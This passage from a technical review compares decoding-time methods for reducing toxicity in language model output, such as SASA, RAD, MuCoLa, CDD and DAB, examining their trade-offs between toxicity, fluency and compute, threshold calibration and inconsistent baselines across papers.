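Like FUDGE, SASA scores only the most likely tokens, because each candidate needs a separate run. Ko and colleagues keep the candidates left after nucleus sampling, about ten according to MIT. RAD scores a fixed number, usually 20.

A longer candidate list can also make the text less fluent. When Deng and Raffel increased the number of candidates from 20 to 50 at a β of 100, average maximum toxicity barely changed, from 0.148 to 0.146, but perplexity rose from 13.7 to 19.0. The extra candidates are tokens to which the language model assigns lower probabilities.

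The drawback is that a method can't choose a token outside the list. If one token has a probability of 95% and nucleus sampling stops at 90%, that token is the only candidate, and steering can't change the outcome at any strength. This may explain one of the failures that Ko and colleagues list, in which the prompt complained about automated voices that "don't give a" and SASA completed the phrase with the usual swear word.

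Ko and colleagues measured the running time and memory of both methods:

| Method | GPT2-Large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.1 hours, 3.1 GB | 2.9 hours, 15.5 GB |
| SASA | 2.9 hours, 3.8 GB | 3.1 hours, 17.3 GB |
| RAD | 5.5 hours, 4.3 GB | 5.6 hours, 16.7 GB |

SASA increased running time by 38% for GPT2-Large and 7% for Llama-2-7b. The comparison with RAD is unfair, because RAD's efficiency comes mainly from storing earlier results, and Ko and colleagues ran it without doing so.

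Counting arithmetic operations gives a very different ranking. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD with 20 candidates needs 3.4 times as many operations as plain GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as many as plain LLaMA 65B, because the small reward model adds few operations to those of a large language model. SASA runs the language model itself for each candidate, so 20 candidates require about 20 times as many operations, whatever the model's size.

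The measured times are probably so much lower because a graphics card can process the candidates in parallel. When it generates one text at a time, it spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and weights loaded once can be used for all the candidates. The run for the chosen candidate can also supply the logits for the next step. On a server already busy with many users' requests, the extra operations would add more time. SASA's higher memory use with Llama-2-7b also fits this explanation, since the program must hold the large model's activations for several candidates at once.

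PPLM takes much more computation than ordinary generation, whatever the model's size. Deng and Raffel estimate that it takes four times as much, but they count only one update per token. With three to ten updates, their method gives 10 to 31 times as much.

Once SASA has the hidden states, checking them for another attribute requires only one more direction and one more multiplication per candidate. Ko suggests in the MIT article that the method could steer output toward several values at once, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, though the experiments cover only toxicity.

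### Does a direction that predicts toxicity also control it?

A classifier can find information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use. For example, a direction might predict toxicity because it reflects a topic that often attracts abuse. Changing the activations along that direction could change the topic without making the text less hostile.

This matters less for SASA, which only needs scores that rank the candidates correctly. It controls the text by choosing tokens, and the model then continues from them as usual. But methods that change activations, such as PPLM, rely on the direction having the intended effect on what the model generates.

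*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this on attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier positions. LLaMA-3-8B has 1,024 of them. One ranking ordered the heads by how accurately a probe, a linear classifier trained on a single head's output, detected toxic text.

The other ranking used an estimate of each head's causal effect, called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a feature of the text, this is the probability that the text would be toxic with the feature and non-toxic without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimated a lower bound from recorded activations. They used a statistical model to account for influences that all heads share, such as the topic.

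They then switched off the top heads from each list and had LLaMA-3-8B continue prompts based on ToxiGen. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored the output.

| Heads switched off | Toxicity, causal ranking | Perplexity, causal ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 12.9 | 0.244 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 14.0 | 0.258 | 17.9 |
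| 24 | 0.218 | 15.4 | 0.237 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 16.1 | 0.239 | 30.5 |

Turning off more heads in the order of the causal ranking steadily reduced toxicity. With the probe ranking, toxicity hardly changed and even rose slightly at 12 heads, while the text became much less fluent. The heads that best predicted toxicity therefore did not contribute the most to it, and some were important for ordinary language.

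The effects are small, though. Without any intervention, the toxicity score in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 0.034, which is close to the largest reduction in the table (0.041). Perplexity under the causal ranking rose by 24% with 36 heads turned off, although Wang and colleagues describe it as close to the baseline.

Choosing heads with probes still works better than choosing them at random. In another test, Wang and colleagues shifted the outputs of 36 heads away from the average for toxic text and towards the average for similar non-toxic text. Toxicity fell by 2% with random heads, 18% with the probe ranking and 31% with the causal ranking. A simpler version, which applied one fixed shift to all texts, gave lower toxicity with the causal ranking in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. The probe ranking also gave lower toxicity than the unsteered model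 every time.

One of their control experiments is hard to interpret. To show that the match between toxic and non-toxic texts mattered, they shuffled the non-toxic texts before averaging the differences, and the benefit almost disappeared. But shuffling can't change the result of the formula they give, because the average difference is the same however the texts are paired. The program must have done something different from the formula.

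The causal ranking also depends on assumptions, because its scores come from recorded activations, not from interventions. The scores are only as accurate as the statistical model's account of shared influences, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully identified the causes of toxic output. The heads they found also have other functions. Shifting 36 of them in LLaMA-3-8B lowered the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 51.4% to 46.7%.

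### Can toxic training data make toxicity easier to separate?

How well a linear classifier works also depends on the language model's training data. A model has far more features to represent than its hidden states have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If the direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for an unrelated feature, moving a hidden state one unit along the toxicity direction also moves it 0.8 units along the other.

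Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that filtering toxic text out of the training data makes this overlap worse. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the data overlapped more with others, and the overlap shrank as those features became more common.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, on the same amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%.

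Toxicity was easier to detect in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, using ToxiGen statements with human ratings, and average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 4chan text. The gain was larger among the most accurate heads, which they used for steering.

To steer the models, they shifted the outputs of the 30 best heads away from toxicity. The table shows average Perspective scores (0 to 100) and the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

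| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan text | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan text | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan text | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan text | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan text | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan text | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under medium steering and had a lower loss. The advantage was less consistent when both models had a loss of almost 2.9. The 4chan model then scored much lower on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3).

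The models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 25%, but steering worked best at 10% and became less effective beyond that. The results come from small models, and Li and colleagues recommend finding the right share by experiment for each model. The steering also has to stay on, because without it a model trained this way is more toxic than one trained on clean data.

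## What happens when the constraint is made stricter?

A user can tighten a constraint by lowering the threshold ε or by raising the steering strength β. Both remove more toxic text, but they affect harmless text differently. A perfect filter blocks every text that scores above ε and leaves the relative frequencies of the rest unchanged, however low ε is. Raising β shifts probability from higher-scoring texts to lower-scoring ones, even when all of them are harmless.

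Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations, and a constraint of strength k multiplies the probability of each by exp(−k × its toxicity probability) before rescaling.

| Continuation | Toxicity probability | No constraint | Threshold of 0.5 | Strength of 2.6 | Strength of 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.01 | 60% | 62% | 67% | 77% |
| loud | 0.10 | 37% | 38% | 33% | 23% |
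| stupid | 0.90 | 3% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.004% |

At a strength of 7.8, "stupid" has almost disappeared, but "loud", a word few people would object to, has also lost more than a third of its probability. The threshold removes "stupid" completely and leaves the ratio between the other two words unchanged.

A steering strength is suited to limiting average toxicity across many texts. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that, of all the ways to lower an average score to a given level, this kind of exponential reweighting changes the original distribution least. But a low average can still include a few very toxic texts, so limiting the toxicity of every text requires a threshold.

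### The least distortion a perfect filter needs

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, describe the best possible filter for such a limit. Let a(y) be the probability that the language model writes text y, and let Z be the share of its texts that are acceptable. The filter that changes the model least drops the unacceptable texts and divides the probabilities of the others by Z:

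g(y) = a(y) / Z if y is acceptable, and 0 otherwise

Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is

KL(g ‖ a) = Σ g(y) ln(g(y) / a(y)) = Σ g(y) ln(1/Z) = −ln Z

Any other distribution q that produces only acceptable text is further away. For every acceptable text, a(y) equals Z × g(y), so

KL(q ‖ a) = KL(q ‖ g) − ln Z

The first term on the right is never negative, which makes −ln Z the minimum. Whatever a method adds to it is avoidable.

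For ordinary prompts, the minimum is tiny. In the GPT-2 baseline that Kumar and colleagues use, 52% of prompts lead to at least one toxic text in 25 continuations. If all prompts carry the same risk, the chance that all 25 are acceptable is Z²⁵ = 0.48, so

−ln Z = −(ln 0.48) / 25 ≈ 0.029

A divergence of 0.029 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per 20-token continuation means that each acceptable continuation becomes about 3% more likely. This could hardly reduce fluency. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so even if the removed texts had been the most predictable possible, the average perplexity would rise only from 25.45 to 26.2.

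Assuming that every prompt is equally risky makes the estimate too low. If 40% of prompts produced toxic text one time in five and the rest less than one time in a hundred, the toxicity probability would still be 0.52, but the average minimum would be 0.095 nats, which is three times the equal-risk estimate but still small. Losses much larger than this must come mostly from imperfect classifiers and samplers.

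A classifier's errors alone can cause more distortion than the minimum needed to exclude toxic text. A classifier that is right 93% of the time accepts only about 90% of GPT-2's continuations, which raises the minimum distortion to 0.10 nats, mostly because it rejects harmless text.

Samplers add to the distortion when they don't reproduce the ideal distribution. Rejection sampling, which draws complete drafts until one passes, reproduces it exactly and takes only 1.03 drafts on average when 97% of drafts are acceptable, but banning tokens one at a time generally doesn't reproduce it. Suppose a model writes "very" or "quite" with equal probability. After "very", it writes "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10% of the time, and after "quite" these probabilities are reversed. If "bad" is forbidden, the ideal filter returns "quite good" 90% of the time, because most texts that began with "very"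 would have failed. A program that deletes "bad" from the list of candidates returns "very good" and "quite good" equally often. The ideal filter's divergence from the original model is 0.69 nats, and the program's is 1.20.

Rejection sampling takes a lot of compute when Z is small. Kim and colleagues reduce this by first training a second model to imitate the ideal distribution and then filtering that model's drafts. They prove that a good imitation limits the number of failed drafts and the distortion. Training alone can't replace the filter, because fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

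### MuCoLa's threshold experiment

Kumar and colleagues ran MuCoLa, their whole-draft method, with four thresholds on a random sample of 100 non-toxic prompts.

| Threshold ε | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Grammaticality | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.268 | 32.1 | 87.5% | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.352 | 0.200 | 33.0 | 87.5% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.320 | 0.158 | 31.2 | 86.3% | 0.83 |
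| 0.01 | 0.302 | 0.094 | 28.8 | 87.1% | 0.82 |

Tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 cut the toxicity probability by almost two-thirds. With about 100 prompts, chance could explain the differences between neighboring rows but is unlikely to explain the difference between the first and last rows. Perplexity and diversity both fell slightly.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that, unlike earlier methods, theirs does not trade fluency for control. The perplexities are consistent with that but are weak evidence for it. By the paper's own criterion, good text has a perplexity close to that of unsteered text. The paper gives two figures for unsteered GPT-2, 25.45 in the main toxicity table and 38.6 in the table's caption, and neither comes from the 100 prompts. The strictest threshold gives the best text if the baseline is 25.45 and the worst if it is 38.6. The 38.6 figure also appears in the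 sentiment experiment, so its use in the caption is probably a copying error.

The experiment is also too noisy to detect a small loss of fluency. At a threshold of 0.01, starting the drafts from zeros instead of random tokens left both toxicity measures the same but raised perplexity from 28.8 to 35.3, a larger change than any produced by varying the threshold.

A drop in perplexity can be a side effect of the search. MuCoLa selects the most probable draft that meets the constraint, and a stricter limit may make the search run longer, which would give it more time to converge on common wording. The decline in distinct word pairs fits this explanation. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that control reduces diversity somewhat. When the search fails, MuCoLa returns unsteered text, and they don't report how often this happened at each threshold.

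In the first row, which has the loosest threshold, perplexity was already 32.1, well above 26.2, the highest a perfect filter could produce. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that MuCoLa's sampler reduces fluency somewhat at every threshold and that a stricter threshold reduces it only slightly more. The minimum-distortion calculation predicts this small additional loss for prompts that rarely lead to toxic text.

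### SASA at higher strengths

SASA steers with a linear classifier on the model's own hidden states, and it has a strength setting instead of a threshold. Ko and colleagues ran it at strengths from 10 to 500 on ordinary non-toxic prompts and on challenging prompts that reliably provoke toxic text. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7b. They measured perplexity with the larger Llama-2-70b.

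| Strength β | Toxicity probability, ordinary | Perplexity, ordinary | Toxicity probability, challenging | Perplexity, challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.190 | 5.14 | 0.974 | 5.28 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 5.83 | 0.942 | 5.72 |
| 50 | 0.054 | 7.01 | 0.686 | 6.75 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 7.34 | 0.569 | 7.03 |
| 300 | 0.023 | 7.54 | 0.468 | 7.17 |
| 500 | 0.021 | 7.59 | 0.447 | 7.20 |

Most of the change happens by the time the strength, β, reaches 100. As β grows, SASA gets closer to always picking the candidate with the highest margin, and once it does, raising β further has no effect. SASA can choose only from the tokens that nucleus sampling leaves, which keeps perplexity from rising indefinitely but also limits how much toxicity it can remove. At the highest strength, nearly half of the challenging prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation.

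Fluency fell more on ordinary prompts than on challenging ones, with perplexity rising by 48% and 36% respectively, although the ordinary prompts needed much less correction. If we again assume equal risk, a perfect filter could have removed all the toxic continuations of ordinary prompts without raising perplexity above 5.2. The rest of the increase occurs largely because the method keeps choosing between harmless words.

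With GPT2-Large, perplexity rose more on the challenging prompts, from 6.88 to 15.40, than on the ordinary ones, from 6.62 to 12.12. But the 83% increase on ordinary prompts is still far out of proportion to the toxicity on those prompts.

An example from Ko and colleagues shows how higher perplexity can affect the text. The prompt ended with "I became this hypocritical, judgmental". At a strength of 10, the model continued with "self-righteous, self-absorbed". At 500, it wrote "person who judges other people for judging others" and continued in the same circular way. In another example, the prompt ended with "politically correct", and the next word was the same vulgarity at both strengths.

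Profanity was generally the most persistent kind of toxicity. On the challenging prompts, the highest constraint strength reduced the rate of threats, as measured by Perspective, from 0.308 to 0.024 and the rate of insults from 0.76 to 0.18, but the rate of profanity only from 0.93 to 0.38.

### Adding a list of banned words

Profanity is the easiest kind of toxicity to catch with a word list. Ko and colleagues combined SASA with a list of 403 banned words, whose probabilities they set to zero, and repeated the test on the challenging prompts with Llama-2-7b.

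| Strength β | Average maximum toxicity, SASA alone | Perplexity, SASA alone | Average maximum toxicity, with list | Perplexity, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.829 | 5.72 | 0.517 | 14.15 |
| 50 | 0.624 | 6.75 | 0.318 | 18.02 |
| 100 | 0.528 | 7.03 | 0.247 | 18.84 |
| 500 | 0.426 | 7.20 | 0.178 | 19.66 |

At a strength of 500, the list reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 and the toxicity probability from 0.447 to 0.080, but it also raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. SASA alone did not come close to either effect at any strength.

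The list bans words regardless of how the sentence can continue, like the program that deleted "bad" after "very". By the time the model reaches a banned word, the text before it may leave no natural alternative. Perplexity probably overstates the damage, though. When a prompt is full of swearing, the reference model assigns a higher probability to more swearing, so any clean continuation will have higher perplexity. Human ratings would be needed to distinguish awkward text from text that is merely politer than the prompt.

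### CDD's thresholds

CDD, which projects the output of a diffusion model, enforces a toxicity threshold on the whole text. Cardei and colleagues tested it on 1,000 toxic prompts, with continuations of 100 tokens. The table adds the least distortion a perfect filter would need at each threshold, calculated from the share of unconstrained texts that exceeded that threshold.

| Threshold | Violations without constraint | Violations with CDD | Mean perplexity | Median perplexity | Least distortion (nats) |
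|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 46.7 | 39.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 17.2% | 0% | 54.9 | 43.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 23.2% | 0% | 59.4 | 44.2 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 32.1% | 0% | 61.6 | 45.4 | 0.39 |

The zeros are the verdict of the same classifier that guided the search.

Median perplexity rose by 9% at the loosest threshold and by 14% at the strictest, so most of the increase came from having any constraint at all. The mean rose two to three times as much because a minority of texts became much less fluent. Cardei and colleagues also used a language model to rate coherence, and the ratings did not fall, but the unconstrained texts had scored only 20 out of 100, which left little room for a decline.

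The search settings affect perplexity more than the toxicity limit does. Cardei and colleagues tried 36 combinations of step size, initial penalty and number of steps on 200 prompts. Every combination met the limit, but mean perplexity ranged from 54 to 126, while the median stayed between 42 and 48. They used the combination with the lowest mean for the main experiment, so a different choice would have made the constraint look more harmful to fluency.

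In their tests of FUDGE, which reweights tokens using a classifier's predictions about the finished text, raising the strength from 1 to 9 increased mean perplexity from 20 to 82 but barely reduced the share of texts above the 0.5 toxicity limit, from 20.0% to 19.6%. The share for unsteered GPT-2 was 21.6%, so the classifier was giving little useful guidance.

### Why 0.01 from one classifier isn't 0.01 from another

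A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, people should judge 20% of the texts it scores at 0.2 to be toxic. A threshold has a fixed meaning only if the classifier is calibrated for the kind of text it will score.

Balancing the training classes breaks this match. The choice of labels can also break it, as can moving from complete news comments to short fragments of machine-written text.

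At MuCoLa's loosest setting, every continuation had to score below 0.5 on its own classifier, yet for 27% of prompts Perspective scored at least one of the 25 continuations above 0.5. Some of these cases come from the unsteered texts that MuCoLa returns when its search fails, and the rest come from texts on which the two classifiers disagreed.

Even a perfectly calibrated threshold of 0.01 wouldn't bring the toxicity probability down to 0.01, because toxicity probability is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. If each text has a 1% chance of being toxic, that share is 22%.

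Published thresholds are mostly conventions. Kumar and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.01, and Cardei and colleagues use three round numbers. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* uses 0.5 to limit computing time and notes that a prompt typically has no single best toxicity level.

A better way is to choose the threshold on held-out text, which played no part in training the classifier. The text should come from the language model that will be constrained, with prompts like those it will receive. People label each continuation as toxic or harmless, and the classifier scores it. The developer can then compare thresholds by what they let through and what they reject. With invented numbers for 1,000 continuations, 30 of them toxic, the result might look like this:

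| Threshold | Toxic texts accepted | Harmless texts rejected | Toxic share of accepted texts | Least distortion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 of 30 | 20 of 970 | 1.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 30 | 70 of 970 | 0.4% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 of 30 | 270 of 970 | 0.1% | 0.36 |

A developer who wants fewer than 0.5% of outputs to be toxic would choose a threshold of 0.1. Lowering it to 0.01 would stop three more toxic texts but reject another 200 harmless ones. The same procedure works for any classifier, whatever its scores mean, because the developer uses labeled texts to choose the threshold.

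The lower the rate of toxic texts among those accepted, the larger the sample needed to measure it. If a sample contains only four toxic texts, the true rate could easily be twice the measured one. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of accepted texts are toxic, people would have to check about 300 of them and find none toxic, and for 0.1% they would have to check about 3,000.

The developer also needs to repeat the check on steered output, because searches such as MuCoLa's and CDD's tend to find their classifier's mistakes.

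### Letting users set the threshold

People disagree about what is toxic, so even a well-chosen threshold will be too strict for some readers and too loose for others. In the bachelor's thesis *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Delft University of Technology), Coroi (2026) tested whether a model could follow each person's limits without retraining. The limits came from PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from 75 countries rated AI responses and marked the ones they accepted.

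For each user and each of six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, Coroi set the threshold τ to the median score of the responses that the user had accepted. The scores came from Detoxify. During decoding, the program subtracts a penalty from the log-probability of each of the 20 most likely tokens:

penalty = α Σ w [max(0, ln T − ln τ)]²

Here T is the candidate's score for one kind of toxicity, w is the user's sensitivity to that kind, and α is the strength. The penalty is zero at or below the threshold and grows quickly above it. The thesis compares this with an always-on penalty, α Σ w T, which has no threshold.

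Take a single kind of toxicity, with a sensitivity of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.02. At the strengths used in the thesis, 30,000 for the always-on penalty and 75 for the other, the two penalties multiply a candidate's probability by these factors:

| Candidate's score | Always-on penalty | Penalty above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.000006 | 1 |
| 0.04 | almost 0 | 0.49 |
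| 0.2 | almost 0 | 0.0004 |

The always-on penalty nearly halves the probability of a token that almost nobody would call toxic. It also almost completely rules out tokens at a level of toxicity the user normally accepts.

Coroi tested an always-on penalty and a penalty with a threshold, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three samples of 200 prompts each. Error was the distance between each response's Perspective scores and those of the response the user had accepted, so text that was less toxic than the user's choice also counted as an error. The always-on penalty could affect about 78% of the prompts and reduced the error by 21%. The penalty with a threshold affected only 13% and reduced the error by 15% overall. On the prompts it affected, of which there were only 78, it reduced the error by 34%, compared with 23% for the always-on version. Perplexity rose from 2.05 to 2.24 with the always-on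 penalty and by about half as much with the threshold.

When Coroi raised the always-on strength above 45,000, average perplexity could stay low even though some responses were badly damaged, with perplexities above 110. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which also adapts toxicity to individual users, reports a clearer limit for its own classifier-guided method. On 200 validation prompts, a strength of 10,000 reduced the error by 34% with a perplexity of 2.6, while a strength of 30,000 reduced it by only 31% with a perplexity of 11.7. The best strength depends on the scale of the scores and the weights, so it has to be found by experiment for each system.

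When thresholds are set from past choices, the medians may reflect which responses people happened to see more than how much toxicity they would tolerate, and better tuning can't fix this. PRISM's participants chose responses mainly for being helpful, and the toxicity scores of accepted and rejected responses typically differed by only about 0.01. Asking users directly would give a more reliable limit, and Coroi recommends a study that does so. The thesis did not ask any users whether they preferred the personalised responses.

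## Which methods remove the most toxicity for the least loss of fluency?

No single test covers all of these methods, so the best evidence comes from papers that compared a few of them directly. The best method depends on the setting. RAD does best with GPT2-Large, SASA does best with Llama models on the hardest prompts, and DAB does best among the methods that follow a classifier's gradient. Scores can't be compared across papers, because papers report different scores even for the same model without steering.

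### Why the scores don't line up

Three papers report different toxicity for unsteered GPT2-Large, although all three took their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and their scores from Perspective. The average maximum toxicity is 0.527 in Kumar and colleagues, 0.327 in Ko and colleagues, and 0.385 in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The toxicity probabilities differ more, at 0.520, 0.191 and 0.254 respectively.

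One cause is that Jigsaw has updated the model behind Perspective without announcing the changes, so the same text can get a different score a year later. Results that several papers copied from one another show how large the effect is. In the table below, the older scores appear in the paper by Yidou-Weng and colleagues and the newer ones in the paper by Ko and colleagues. The perplexities match to the second decimal place, so both sets of scores almost certainly describe the same continuations. DAPT, one of the four methods, trains the language model further on non-toxic text.

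| Method | Perplexity in both papers | Toxicity probability, older scores | Toxicity probability, newer scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 32.58 | 0.518 | 0.240 |
| DAPT | 31.21 | 0.360 | 0.093 |
| GeDi | 60.03 | 0.217 | 0.055 |
| DExperts | 32.41 | 0.128 | 0.021 |

Dividing each score by the unsteered baseline doesn't make papers comparable, because PPLM's figure fell by about half between the older and newer scores, while DExperts' fell by more than four-fifths. DExperts reduces GPT2-Large's toxicity probability by 75% on the older scores, from 0.520, and by 92% on the newer ones, from the 0.257 that Deng and Raffel measured. This is likely because toxicity probability counts only texts that score above 0.5. An update that lowers all scores a little moves borderline texts below that threshold but not extreme ones. A good steering method leaves mostly borderline texts, so its figure falls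 more.

Papers often print results copied from earlier work next to their own new ones. The full table by Yidou-Weng and colleagues puts a new baseline of 0.385 beside old scores of 0.428 for DAPT and 0.520 for PPLM, which makes both methods look worse than no steering. But DAPT clearly reduced toxicity compared with the baseline from the same period, 0.527. The table also lists an average maximum toxicity of 0.302 for FUDGE. This is probably a copying error, because Kumar and colleagues report 0.437 for FUDGE and 0.302 for DExperts.

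Perplexity also varies between papers. Ko and colleagues report 6.62 for unsteered GPT2-Large and Kumar and colleagues report 25.45, although both used GPT-2 XL as the reference model. The method of averaging could explain part of the gap. Two texts with perplexities of 5 and 80 have a mean of 42.5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 20. Ko and colleagues list the copied 32.41 for DExperts in the same column as their own 6.62, which makes it look as if DExperts multiplied perplexity by almost five. Compared with 25.45, the increase is 27%. They conclude from this table that RAD is much stronger than the older methods, but for fluency that conclusion depends partly on the mismatched baselines.

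### MuCoLa against the earlier methods

Kumar and colleagues compared MuCoLa with four other methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They judged fluency against the perplexity of unsteered text, which is 25.45 in their results table but 38.6 in its caption. The last two columns below show how far each method's perplexity is from each of these numbers.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distance from 25.45 | Distance from 38.6 |
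|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | – | – |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 0.371 | 12.97 | 12.5 | 25.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 34.6 | 21.4 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 12.8 | 0.4 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 | 4.5 | 8.7 |

Kumar and colleagues say that MuCoLa's perplexity is the closest to that of unsteered text. This is true if the unsteered baseline is 25.45, but if it is 38.6, DExperts is closest, followed by DAPT and then MuCoLa. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured 25.57 in a separate run. However, MuCoLa's lead over DExperts is smaller than it looks, because the original DExperts results had a perplexity of 32.41, only 7.0 above the baseline.

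MuCoLa and DExperts have nearly the same average maximum toxicity, but MuCoLa has a lower toxicity probability. About 88 prompts in 1,000 led to at least one toxic continuation with MuCoLa, compared with 118 with DExperts. With 10,000 prompts, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

Human raters saw little difference between the two methods. Kumar and colleagues took 200 prompts with two continuations each and asked three people to compare them on every pair.

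| Question | MuCoLa better | DExperts better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 8.5% | 9.5% | 82% |
| More on topic | 22.5% | 19% | 58.5% |
| More fluent | 22.5% | 23% | 54.5% |

The toxicity result doesn't contradict Perspective's scores, because the sample was too small to test them. If all prompts carry the same risk, the toxicity probabilities above mean that about 0.4% of MuCoLa's continuations and 0.5% of DExperts' score as toxic. Among 400 continuations from each method, that is one or two toxic texts from MuCoLa and two from DExperts.

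The two methods differ by 8 points of perplexity, but raters who looked for grammatical mistakes favored neither. Perplexity differences of that size in the other tables may be just as hard for readers to notice in the generated text.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that MuCoLa stays more on topic. A gap of 3.5 percentage points would turn up by chance about 6% of the time even if all 1,200 judgments were independent. They weren't, because three people rated each pair, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

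MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation, while DExperts takes two to three times as long, according to Yidou-Weng and colleagues. On ordinary prompts, MuCoLa's extra computation yields a lower Perspective score but no improvement that raters could reliably see.

### DAB's rerun of the gradient methods

In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang tested DAB and four other methods on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. LM-Steer, one of the four, learns a linear transformation of the language model's embeddings from training data and uses no classifier during decoding. The grammaticality column shows the average probability, according to a classifier, that a text is acceptable English. The last column shows the texts' toxicity as scored by the classifier that guided the search.

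| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Grammaticality | Steering classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.269 | 7.6% | 58.0 | 0.69 | 0.098 |
| COLD | 0.266 | 10.2% | 38.9 | 0.67 | 0.136 |
| LM-Steer | 0.265 | 7.9% | 52.7 | 0.72 | – |
| BOLT | 0.264 | 6.8% | 27.3 | 0.83 | 0.065 |
| DAB | 0.211 | 6.8% | 25.6 | 0.81 | 0.057 |

DAB has the lowest average maximum toxicity, and the other four methods score about the same as each other. DAB and BOLT are far more fluent than the other three. DAB's advantage over BOLT is only in toxicity. Neither is clearly more fluent, because BOLT's perplexity has a margin of error of 2.2 and its grammaticality is slightly higher than DAB's.

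MuCoLa's perplexity of 58.0 in Pynadath and Zhang's rerun is almost twice the 29.92 that Kumar and colleagues reported. Part of the difference is probably because Pynadath and Zhang computed the perplexity of the whole text, while Kumar and colleagues computed that of the continuation given the prompt. The sentiment results support this explanation, because the prompts there are as short as "The horse" and the choice should matter little. On that task, MuCoLa's perplexity was 34.8 in the rerun, compared with the 19.1 to 32.9 that Kumar and colleagues measured with the same kind of training data, depending on the length of the text.

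This can't explain why MuCoLa did so much worse than DAB, since the rerun treated all five methods alike. MuCoLa is supposed to return texts that its classifier scores below 0.01, but the average in the last column is 0.098. If Pynadath and Zhang kept that threshold, at least 9% of the outputs must have missed it, even if all of those scored the maximum of 1. MuCoLa's search evidently failed often and fell back on unsteered text, which may explain the gap.

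The rerun has no row for unsteered GPT-2, so it can't show which method stays closest to the original model. DAB and BOLT always take the token with the highest adjusted logit, so a fair baseline for them would be unsteered GPT-2 with greedy decoding.

### SASA or RAD?

SASA scores candidate tokens with the language model's own hidden states, while RAD uses a separate reward model. Because the same β has different effects in the two methods, a fair comparison needs settings with similar perplexity. The table pairs such settings from the experiments by Ko and colleagues, except in the last row, which shows both methods on AttaQ, a set of questions written to provoke harmful answers. Each cell gives average maximum toxicity, then perplexity.

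| Model and prompts | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, ordinary | 0.114 at 10.05 | 0.191 at 10.16 |
| GPT2-Large, challenging | 0.383 at 10.26 | 0.545 at 11.47 |
| Llama-2-7b, ordinary | 0.143 at 6.41 | 0.188 at 7.01 |
| Llama-2-7b, challenging | 0.481 at 7.33 | 0.426 at 7.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, challenging | 0.408 at 7.40 | 0.283 at 7.39 |
| Llama-2-7b, AttaQ | 0.264 at 10.5 | 0.142 at 6.3 |

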